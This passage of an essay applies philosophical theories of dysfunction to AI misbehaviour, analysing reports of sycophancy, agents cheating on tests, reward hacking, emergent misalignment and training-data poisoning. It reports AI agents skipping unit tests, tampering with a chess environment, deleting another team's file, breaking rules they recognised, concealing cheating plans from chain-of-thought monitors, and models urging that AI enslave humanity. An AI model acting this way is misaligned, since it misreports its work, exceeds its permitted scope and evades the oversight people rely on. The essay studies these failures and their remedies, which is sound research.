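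Fagerberg and Garson admit that almost every other theorist accepts more distant functions. The dispute affects how we judge Wakefield's thought experiment about a gosling. Goslings become attached to the first large moving object they see, which is normally their mother, but this one sees a porcupine first. Fagerberg and Garson insist that the attachment mechanism has worked as designed. But if its function also includes attaching the gosling to its mother, it has failed. Similarly, if the training algorithm has the distant function of making models helpful, it failed when it fitted GPT-4o to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

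Even then, the failure would be the algorithm's. Training kept the flattery because it won approval, whether or not it helped anybody, so helping people was never one of the flattery's selected functions. The philosopher Karen Neander accepts that a part can have distant functions, but she holds that it is dysfunctional only when it cannot perform its most specific function.

### Reverting, rewarding and measuring

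Restoring the previous version was certainly the right emergency measure, and it worked quickly. It would also have been a complete repair if the update had damaged the model. But it left the cause in place for the next round of training and brought back whatever flattery the earlier version had. Cheng and colleagues found plenty of flattery in models from six other developers, which had never received OpenAI's update.

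On the strategy view, the remedy is to change the reward. OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This may help if people come to regret bad advice, but the participants in Cheng's experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more and wanted to use it again. A company that judges satisfaction by whether customers return could therefore keep rewarding flattery.

Garson advises finding out what purpose a delusion serves and looking for a healthier way to achieve it. One of Cheng's experiments suggests how that might apply to flattery. The researchers varied the warmth of a chatbot's replies separately from whether the replies endorsed the user's behaviour. Warmth made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a chatbot could perhaps stay friendly while telling users that they were wrong. A colder tone would achieve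 little if the endorsement remained, so OpenAI's plan to offer a choice of personalities will not reduce the harm if the personalities differ only in manner.

If the failure lay in the training process, the company also has to change what it measures. OpenAI promised to add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. These changes would have addressed the mistake in April, when the company had a warning but no agreed way to act on it. They also apply when nobody has identified the cause, since an evaluation can detect flattery whether it comes from thumbs-up ratings, memory or something else. But a measure of flattery needs a standard for how much agreement is right. Without one, a model trained to endorse users less often could score well by contradicting people who were right. Cheng's comparison with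 human judgements is a better starting point, although a Reddit vote doesn't settle who should apologise.

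## Cheating on tasks

People gave the ratings that encouraged GPT-4o's flattery. Often a computer program grades the model instead, and the model can get a high grade without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a particular problem with agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own by running commands, editing files and checking the results.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an example, documented by Baker and colleagues, in which one of OpenAI's agents planned to cheat on a coding task by skipping the unit tests meant to check its code. The plan appeared in the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Skipping tests can work if the grading program only counts failures, because a test that never runs cannot fail. The code then gets full marks even if it does nothing.

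Agents also take shortcuts in other tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in file storage shared by several teams. It freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

What counts as cheating depends partly on the rules of the test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as any action that goes beyond the permitted scope or that the rules explicitly prohibit. NIST, the American standards agency, includes solving a test with information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. An agent may therefore be cheating if it looks up a published solution during a test, even though doing so is a normal part of a programmer's job.

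### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that Faisal reports.

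| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tracker also includes four models with downloadable weights, which cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs. The estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly luck, but luck can't explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

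### Normal compared with what

Even with differences this large, applying Boorse's theory requires someone to choose a reference class. Suppose that some part of each model has the function of keeping it on task, and that the share of runs without cheating measures how well that part works. A model then has a dysfunction if its share falls far enough below the average for the chosen class.

Kingma objected in 2007 that the biological facts do not determine which reference class Boorse should use. Someone with Down's syndrome falls below the typical level of some functions for people of the same age and sex, but not necessarily for people with Down's syndrome. The two comparisons are equally statistical. Boorse can't reject the second on the grounds that everyone in the class has a disorder, because he needs a reference class to determine who has a disorder.

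Boorse can reply that biologists describe males and females, or infants and adults, separately because their bodies work differently. That is a reasonable defence for animals, though Kingma would still ask why biologists' habits should decide who is healthy. Boorse cannot make the same reply about language models, because there is no settled way to group them. Buyers may group them by price, and engineers by size or release date.

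Gray Swan's figures show how much depends on the choice. The averages here are calculated from the nine models in the table above.

| Compared with | Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models, average 18.3% | cheats less than average | cheats less than average |
| The four lowest, average 2.5% | cheats three times as often | cheats more than five times as often |
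| Its own family | lowest of the Gemini 4 models, which range from 8.0% to 19.5% | almost twice the average of the three Claude models, 7.4% |

Gemini 4 Neon is therefore normal among models in general, abnormal compared with the best models, and exemplary within its own family. Opus 5 also looks normal in general, but poor compared with the rest of its family. If xAI and Google withdrew Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average cheating rate of the remaining seven models would be 7.3 percent. Neon and Opus 5 would then both cheat more than average, even though their weights had not changed.

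In a small class, it can also be impossible for any member to count as abnormal. A common convention treats a value as abnormal if it lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, but in a class of *n* members no value can lie more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations away. For a class of Neon and the four models with the lowest rates, that limit is exactly two. Neon's rate is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean of that class, and it would not exceed two even if Neon cheated in every run. Boorse's human classes avoid this problem because they contain millions of people.

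Whether cheating counts as abnormal also depends on the conditions under which agents are compared. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Copying an accepted cheat is therefore abnormal for agents in general but typical for agents in that position.

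Kingma (2010) raised a similar problem about the body in *Paracetamol, Poison, and Polio*. Digestion slows during a sprint, and nobody calls that a disease, because digestion typically slows then. But livers also typically fail after a large overdose of paracetamol. Judging organs by what is typical in their situation would therefore make the poisoned liver healthy, while ignoring the situation would make the sprinter's gut diseased. One could count only normal situations, but Schramme (2021), in *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, thinks this shifts the problem to which situations are normal, which may be even more contested. It would be for AI agents, since working in teams is now an ordinary part of their use.

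### Low functioning and defective functioning

Even if everyone agreed on a reference class, they would still have to decide how far below the average a model must fall to count as malfunctioning. Boorse argues that his conventional cut-off is arithmetic and involves no judgement about anyone's welfare, but critics reply that people still have to choose it.

Schramme, who works broadly within Boorse's framework, argues that a part is defective when it fails to achieve the effect that the next system up requires. This is a test of effectiveness, whereas Boorse assesses a part's efficiency, which comes in degrees. On Schramme's view, a heart is defective when it pumps too little blood to maintain the systems that depend on it, however much other hearts pump. For an adult at rest, the heart needs to pump about five litres a minute. Biologists can use statistics to help discover the required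 level, but it is set by what the dependent systems need.

Schramme's threshold has an advantage when applied to chatbots, because every member of a class can fall below it. Identical copies of a model could all be defective, which Boorse's comparison rules out. The drawback is that somebody must first specify the demands on the larger system. Schramme concedes this, since a heart that is adequate at rest may not be adequate for running. He holds that once researchers have decided which performance interests them, the level it requires is a matter of fact.

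Some simple arithmetic shows how his answer would apply to an agent. Suppose a project consists of *n* tasks, a single cheat ruins it, and the agent cheats on each task independently at the rate *r*. The chance of a clean project is (1 − *r*)^*n*. If a company needs at least half of its projects to be clean, then

*r* ≤ 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*)

For projects of five tasks, the limit is 12.9 percent, so Gemini 4 Neon is good enough but Claude Opus 5 is not. For projects of 20 tasks, the limit is 3.4 percent, which even Claude Fable 5.2 exceeds. The rates in a real company would differ from Gray Swan's, but whether a model is good enough would still depend on the job.

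Schramme also allows one mechanism to compensate for another. A reviewer who caught and corrected nine cheats in ten would reduce Neon's effective rate to 0.8 percent, well within both limits. The model would cheat as often as before, but the system containing it would work. Whether the model still has a dysfunction then depends on whether it and the reviewer belong to the same system, which is much less obvious than it is for a pair of kidneys.

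Schramme adds a clinical threshold, which doctors may set more leniently than the biological one. Any short-sightedness may be a biological dysfunction, but medicine can ignore mild cases because they seldom bother people. A doctor might still diagnose a mild case in a professional sharpshooter. A company could similarly tolerate a little cheating in drafts and none in security work. It may also have to tolerate less over time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

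### Strategy or breakdown

None of these thresholds explains why a model cheats. In Garson's terms, cheating could be a strategy, or a dysfunction in whatever should have kept the model from cheating.

In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) interprets cheating in an experiment by Palisade Research as strategy. The researchers told OpenAI's models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program the models could not beat. The model o3 tampered with the game environment in 88 percent of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted to hack the game in 36 percent of 123 runs. Ward writes that "nothing malfunctioned" because the models pursued the objective they had been given.

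That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Palafox-Harris and Sullivan Bissett argued that a delusion's benefits do not establish that it was selected for. Likewise, the fact that cheating served the objective does not establish that training selected it. Still, in reinforcement learning, a cheat that passes the grader earns the same reward as honest work, so training has probably strengthened such behaviour in some cases.

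A more serious incident also fits the strategy view. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Models cheated in AISI's tests despite knowing the rules. All five models tested broke them, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. This is consistent with strategic cheating, but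 answer thrashing showed that a model can also notice an error and fail to stop, so knowing a rule and acting on it may depend on different mechanisms.

Varying the instructions is a better test of whether a model is able to follow the rules. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. Strict warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. A warning would not restore a missing ability to hold back, so most of this cheating probably did not come from a broken restraint. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and warnings made four models cheat more, which a simple explanation based on strategy does not predict.

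Vaid's results also support both readings. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and fewer, though still most, copied one labelled as rejected. The prospect of success therefore made some difference, but if cheating were only a means to a score, the "rejected" label should have deterred more agents. They may have been imitating whatever was in front of them, which could be a trained habit operating where it no longer helps. That would be a mismatch, like the appetite for sugar that Garson discusses.

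### Desperation inside the model

Research on models' internal states offers the most direct support for treating cheating as a breakdown. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) notes that language models sometimes seem frustrated or anxious when they struggle with a task. The researchers identified patterns of activity inside Claude that correspond to concepts such as "desperate" and "calm". They call these functional emotions because the patterns influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people, but the researchers do not infer that the model feels anything.

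The "desperate" pattern grew stronger in the steps before Claude took a shortcut on a coding task. Hard tasks might produce both the pattern and the cheating, so the researchers changed the pattern directly, a technique known as steering. As they turned it up, the cheating rate rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. Turning up the "calm" pattern reduced cheating. The "desperate" pattern is therefore a cause of cheating.

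Anthropic found something similar in Claude Mythos Preview without steering the model. According to the system card, "desperate" activation rises when the model fails repeatedly at a task, and reward hacking sometimes follows.

Steering shows what the "desperate" pattern causes, but not whether the resulting cheating is a malfunction. On the dysfunction view, some mechanism normally keeps the model to the task, and strong "desperate" activation overwhelms it, much as a student might panic in an exam and copy from a neighbour. But the pattern could also cause cheating while performing its function. In training, a model that has failed several times may benefit from abandoning its approach and trying something unusual. If that raised the score, training would have kept the response, whether or not the unusual method was honest.

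Engineers could test which explanation is right by amplifying the "desperate" activation in tasks where the model has clear evidence that no cheat would raise its score. If the activation serves a strategy, the model should mostly stop cheating and either try another approach or report that it is stuck. If the activation overwhelms a restraint, the model should keep breaking rules for no gain. Engineers could also compare saved copies of the model's weights. If the link between desperation and cheating grew stronger while cheating was earning rewards, training probably selected for it.

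For now, strategy better explains why models cheat at all, since training on a flawed score is enough to produce cheating and plain instructions prevent much of it. The desperation research is more informative about when they cheat. Both explanations can be true, because a model may have learned to cheat in training and do so mainly under pressure.

### Retraining and monitoring

If cheating is a strategy, developers should stop rewarding it and retrain the model. They can check that tests ran, hide some tests, and give credit to agents that report that a task is impossible. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. When agents share their work, catching cheats is not enough, since 34 percent still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Developers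 would also need to remove rejected cheats from the shared record before other agents see them.

Training a model not to express dishonest plans is riskier. Baker and colleagues found that strong training against such reasoning can make a model stop writing down its intention to cheat while it continues to cheat. The developers would then lose the evidence that revealed the plan to skip the unit tests.

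If cheating is a breakdown under pressure, developers should watch for that pressure, for example by monitoring the "desperate" pattern. When it rises after repeated failures, they could pause the agent or pass the task to a person. Reading the agent's output would not reliably reveal the pressure. The Decoder reports that Claude sometimes cheated under "desperate" steering while its reasoning looked methodical and calm. When the researchers instead reduced "calm", Claude had obvious outbursts, including writing in capital letters and celebrating when the tests passed. Training a model to sound composed could therefore remove the visible signs without removing the cause.

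An alarm based on desperation would miss cheating that occurs without it, so developers also need to monitor actions. AISI uses a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting cheating rates as minimums because the model may miss some cases. Such monitoring is useful whether the agent was following a habit or failing under strain, since an action such as deleting a file is equally visible in both cases.

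Retraining would also let developers check the diagnosis. After retraining with the corrected scores, they could amplify "desperate" again and repeat the coding tasks. If cheating stayed rare, the old rewards had probably been sustaining the link between desperation and cheating. If it rose back towards 70 percent, the new training would have left that link intact, and the model might cheat again when it got stuck.

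## Broad misconduct after narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also misbehaved outside coding. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or displays dispositions, that its developers did not intend.

### The insecure-code experiment

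In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe and reuse the training set. Users ask for ordinary help with Python, and in every reply the assistant writes code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for, without warning them. The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, what it really thinks about women and men, and what it would choose if it had one wish.

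The work appeared in Nature in January 2026. According to Nature Asia, the publisher's regional site, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, and about 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were misaligned. The original model gave no such answers. When asked about philosophy, the fine-tuned model sometimes replied that AI should enslave humanity. Nature Asia also reports that the effect occurred in a model from Alibaba.

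Betley's team also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned. The team's explanation was that an assistant can write insecure code for a teacher without bad intentions.

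In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code on four models. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better alignment.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
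| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so fine-tuning of any kind can do some harm, though insecure code did much more.

### A persona inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in the model's internal states. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, in this case 2.1 million. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with each one. Ten strongly influenced misconduct.

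In ordinary text, the strongest feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code, so strengthening the villain lowers the loss on the training examples and also brings out the villain's other habits. Some reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice mentioned such a character in their chains of thought, for example a "bad boy persona".

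Later work supports the idea that the character existed before the bad training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant pattern before any misaligned training. Researchers can make a model learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same by adding a penalty to the training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) offers a reason why this doesn't happen without the penalty: it reports that the general solution, broad misalignment, has a lower loss and survives disturbance better.

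### Permission to cheat

These training sets were artificial, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same spread under more realistic conditions. After their model learned reward hacking on coding tasks, its misconduct went well beyond cheating. Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, told 80,000 Hours that the model attempted sabotage when the researchers set it to work on a real codebase for safety research. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard alignment training made the model behave well in chat but not on agentic tasks. The misconduct no longer spread, it reports, when the researchers used documents like those in pretraining to break the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

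A simpler method is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. Dubiński and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the spread in Anthropic's experiments. It is an example of inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and remove it afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the technique with a model trained on answers in Spanish and in capital letters. If the model is told during training always to speak Spanish, it later answers in English, often in capitals. Because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, the model does not adopt it as a general habit. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, obtained similar results for reward hacking by asking for code that passes only the tests supplied.

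Tan and colleagues see Betley's innocent-purpose control as another case of inoculation, because the teacher's request explains the insecure code just as the instruction explains the Spanish.

### A poisoned organ or a sound inference

Training on insecure code may have damaged a disposition to behave well that earlier training had established, as a toxin damages a liver. Alternatively, the learning process may have worked normally and inferred a bad character from bad examples. In that case, the model resembles Wakefield's gosling, whose attachment mechanism worked normally but fixed on a porcupine.

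The innocent-purpose control favours inference. If the code were the toxin, both models should have been poisoned, since they trained on the same code. An inference depends on what the code is evidence of, which a little probability makes clear. After *n* examples,

odds of a malicious character = earlier odds × (*P*(reply given malicious) / *P*(reply given helpful))^*n*

Suppose a malicious assistant would put a security flaw in half of its replies, and a helpful assistant would do so in 5 percent. Each flawed reply multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by ten, so six of them raise those odds from one in a million to even. But if a teacher has asked for the flaw, both assistants would supply it, and even thousands of examples would leave the odds unchanged. Gradient descent has a similar effect without doing this calculation, because it strengthens whatever makes the training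 replies more probable.

A defender of the damage reading can reply that training changed the innocent-purpose model less. Training changes a model more when the model considers the reply unlikely. If the model gives the next token a probability *p*, the training signal raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. If a flawed line has a probability of 0.1 after a plain request and 0.8 after the teacher's request, 1 − *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Tan and colleagues explain inoculation in roughly this way. Researchers could test the reply by training the innocent-purpose model until its weights had changed as much as those of the misaligned model. If it still behaved well in ordinary conversation, the amount of change would not explain the difference.

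When Dubiński and colleagues reran the control, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they worded the questions like the teachers' requests in the training set, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions, and GPT-4o showed little of the effect, at 0.3 percent. So for GPT-4.1, the innocent purpose did more to confine the misconduct to prompts like those in training than to prevent it. This is hard to explain on the inference reading, because the model should have had nothing bad to infer.

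In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain the spread of misconduct without appealing to character. They measured how close each test question lay to the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get worse answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct. They conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. This also counts against damage, since it means that the spread follows an ordinary and predictable pattern of generalisation. The inference reading may be right that the machinery is intact, but wrong, or at least incomplete, about what the model infers.

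Three other findings count more directly against damage:

- Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The bad examples cannot have worked by destroying safety training that was never there. In reinforcement learning, however, models without safety training became more misaligned than the others, so such training may give some protection.
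- Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with nothing worse than odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It is hard to say what would be toxic about that. The model may have taken the tastes as a sign of a perverse character, though this is a guess.
- Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two small models on advice written in an evil character and, separately, on advice that was merely wrong. The wrong advice lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge but caused almost no misalignment. The evil character had the opposite effect. Neurologists use such patterns to argue that two functions are separate, and here the pattern suggests that misconduct does not result from a general loss of ability. But the evil advice was openly malicious, which makes its spread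 less surprising than that of insecure code.

The best evidence for damage comes from Costa and Vicente. They asked models to play 100 people and answer a questionnaire about morals ten times as each one. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 73 percent of the time, up from 19 percent. The models' answers also varied more when they repeated a question as the same person, and a measure of consistency fell by 75 percent on average across the four model families.

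The researchers then looked inside Qwen3 to see how many independent directions its representations of 1,000 characters varied along. Their measure was the participation ratio,

*PR* = (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*²

where each *λ* is the amount of variation along one direction. If the variation is spread equally over ten directions, *PR* is ten, and if it all lies along one, *PR* is one. The ratio was lower in the misaligned model than in the original or the one trained on secure code, most clearly in the final layers. The model had apparently lost some of its ability to tell characters apart.

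That would be a dysfunction on Boorse's theory, if playing varied characters contributes to whatever goal we choose for the model. Copies fine-tuned from the same weights on secure code make a fair reference class, and Costa and Vicente have identified something that underperforms. But secure code also reduced consistency, by 60 percent, without making the GPT models misaligned. Much of this damage therefore comes from fine-tuning in general. A model can also play characters crudely without playing a wicked one, so the loss may accompany the misconduct without explaining most of it.

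On Wakefield's account of function, emergent misalignment differs from GPT-4o's flattery because training rewarded the flattery directly, whereas nobody rewarded a model for recommending that AI enslave humanity. If Wang and colleagues are right, training strengthened the toxic persona because that persona made insecure code more probable, and the broader misconduct was a by-product, as the heart's noise is a by-product of pumping blood. The persona feature would then be performing its selected function, and its wider effects would have no function. There would be a dysfunction only if some other part, such as a restraint built by safety training, had stopped working, but that restraint might be intact and outweighed.

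### Cure and relapse

If bad training had destroyed something in the model, recovery should be slow and require training much like the original. If the model had instead inferred a character from the bad examples, that character should change quickly with training on contrary examples. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. Within 35 steps of four examples each, misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps.

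The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of misconduct had not fully fallen back to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This retraining had apparently removed the general tendency to misbehave more fully than the specific habit of writing insecure code.

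*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that superficial differences between datasets can make such recoveries look faster than they are. Models still went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment after the researchers evened out these differences. This counts against comparing misalignment to an injury, since an injured organ would be unlikely to recover so often. The researchers also found little sign of a stable internal change accompanying misalignment, which is a problem for the persona account as well.

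The two readings also predict relapse under different conditions. If the training weakened the model as disease weakens an organ, misconduct should return under any kind of strain, but if it taught the model a character, misconduct should return when a prompt resembles the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, which puts no more strain on a model.

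Further training made relapse much rarer but did not rule it out. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers asked for the answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41 percent. The original model's rate was zero. Anthropic's model, which behaved well in chat but misbehaved on agentic tasks, may be a more serious example of the same problem.

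These results fit the inference reading better if the model can infer a different character for each setting. But behavior that appears only when someone mentions fish hardly counts as a character, and Li and colleagues' similarity account explains the fish result equally well. On either account, developers need to test the model in settings that resemble the bad training to know whether a cure has worked.

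### Prevention

If bad data is a toxin, developers should remove it or dilute it. Some evidence supports this. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong or three quarters of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5 percent bad data, before any misconduct was visible. It might therefore serve as an early warning.

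The amount of bad data in a training set does not reliably predict its effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compares the effects of training on different subsets, each 5 percent of a harmful dataset. One subset led to misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time and another up to 60 percent. This alone does not refute the view that bad data damages a model as a toxin damages a body, since toxins also differ in strength. But it does mean that a developer who removes most of the bad examples may leave the most influential ones.

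In a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data could pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*). Even when it works as designed, a monitor that looks for misconduct in each example can miss what the examples imply about the assistant.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a related problem in Google's Gemini, whose fine-tuning data includes replies written by another model. The paper examines three unwanted traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the training examples did not remove the date confusion or the blackmail, but having a different model write the replies did. The choice of model had less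 effect on negative emotion. If the examples were simply toxic, deleting them should have worked at least as well as replacing them. Unlike deletion, replacement gives the model evidence of how the assistant ought to behave.

Diluting bad training examples with harmless ones can even increase misalignment. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small model on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction saying that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. When they tested it with the same instruction, 6.7 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, not far above the untrained model's 4.3 percent. They then replaced four fifths of the training examples with harmless answers given under an ordinary instruction. The rate under the grading instruction rose to 15.7 percent, while the rate under the ordinary instruction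 stayed at 4.5 percent.

Clarke and colleagues argue that the bad examples alone do not show whether the cheating goes with the task or with the instruction. Harmless answers to similar tasks show that it goes with the instruction, so the model learns to misbehave when it sees the instruction. They compare this to Pavlovian conditioning. If a light and a bell always precede food together, an animal that relies on the light may learn little about the bell. Showing it the light without food weakens that association and lets it learn about the bell.

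They also give a simple formula for the share of a trait that the model shows when the trigger is present:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constant *a* represents the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task, and *c* represents its resistance to linking the trait with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 0.03.

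An experiment with a harmless trait had a similar result. A model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and the lists contained no German. A second model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction to the training data, the model answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael. The formula is only a sketch, and it doesn't explain why one model learned the trait from a very large number of poisoned examples alone. The experiments also used small models. Even so, diluting the poisoned examples strengthened their effect, which fits the toxin analogy poorly but follows naturally from learning by contrast.

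On the inference reading, the remedy is to change what the examples imply, as permission does. The wording of the instruction matters, as one would expect if the model responds to meaning. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction saying the model's code often contains subtle errors prevented the spread of misconduct, while a similar instruction that did not mention errors failed. In another test, the instruction "You are Bob" inoculated the model against speaking Spanish only after it had learned that Bob speaks Spanish.

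But the instruction that permits bad behavior can later trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to do so. When they repeated the instruction with unrelated questions, 21.6 percent of the answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written its own. The lower figure is probably the better guide to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Adding written reasoning to the training examples also reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

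The experiment by Clarke and colleagues suggests that giving permission only for the examples that contain cheating is particularly risky, because the ordinary examples then teach the model that the permission is what matters. They propose removing or standardising features that distinguish one source of training data from another, such as templates and tags, before mixing the data, but they have not yet tested this.

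## Failures outside the training conditions

The models that produced malicious output after fine-tuning had been trained on bad examples. Other systems fail because their training left out conditions they later encountered. Philosophers of psychiatry developed this idea of a mismatch between past and present conditions to explain human minds, which evolved in small bands of hunter-gatherers and now have to cope with cities.

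### Broken parts and changed surroundings

Murphy and Stich (2011), in *Darwin in the Madhouse*, treat the mind as a network of specialised mechanisms that natural selection built, and they classify mental troubles by where the problem lies. If it lies within the person, either a mechanism is broken or a sound mechanism is receiving bad input. For example, some people with long-lasting low mood feel that they do more for others than others do for them. Their mechanism for judging fair exchange may be faulty, or it may be sound but lack correct information about what their culture counts as a favour. Teaching them the local rules might help only if the mechanism is sound.

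If the problem lies in the environment, nothing in the mind is malfunctioning. In one theory that Murphy and Stich discuss, depression evolved as a response to losing status. In a small group, low mood could prompt someone to give up a losing strategy and find another niche. Today people compare themselves with the most accomplished people on earth, so this response is triggered often and there is no better niche to find. Murphy and Stich admit that such theories are speculative, but their distinction between problems caused by a broken mental mechanism and problems caused by a changed environment doesn't depend on this one being true.

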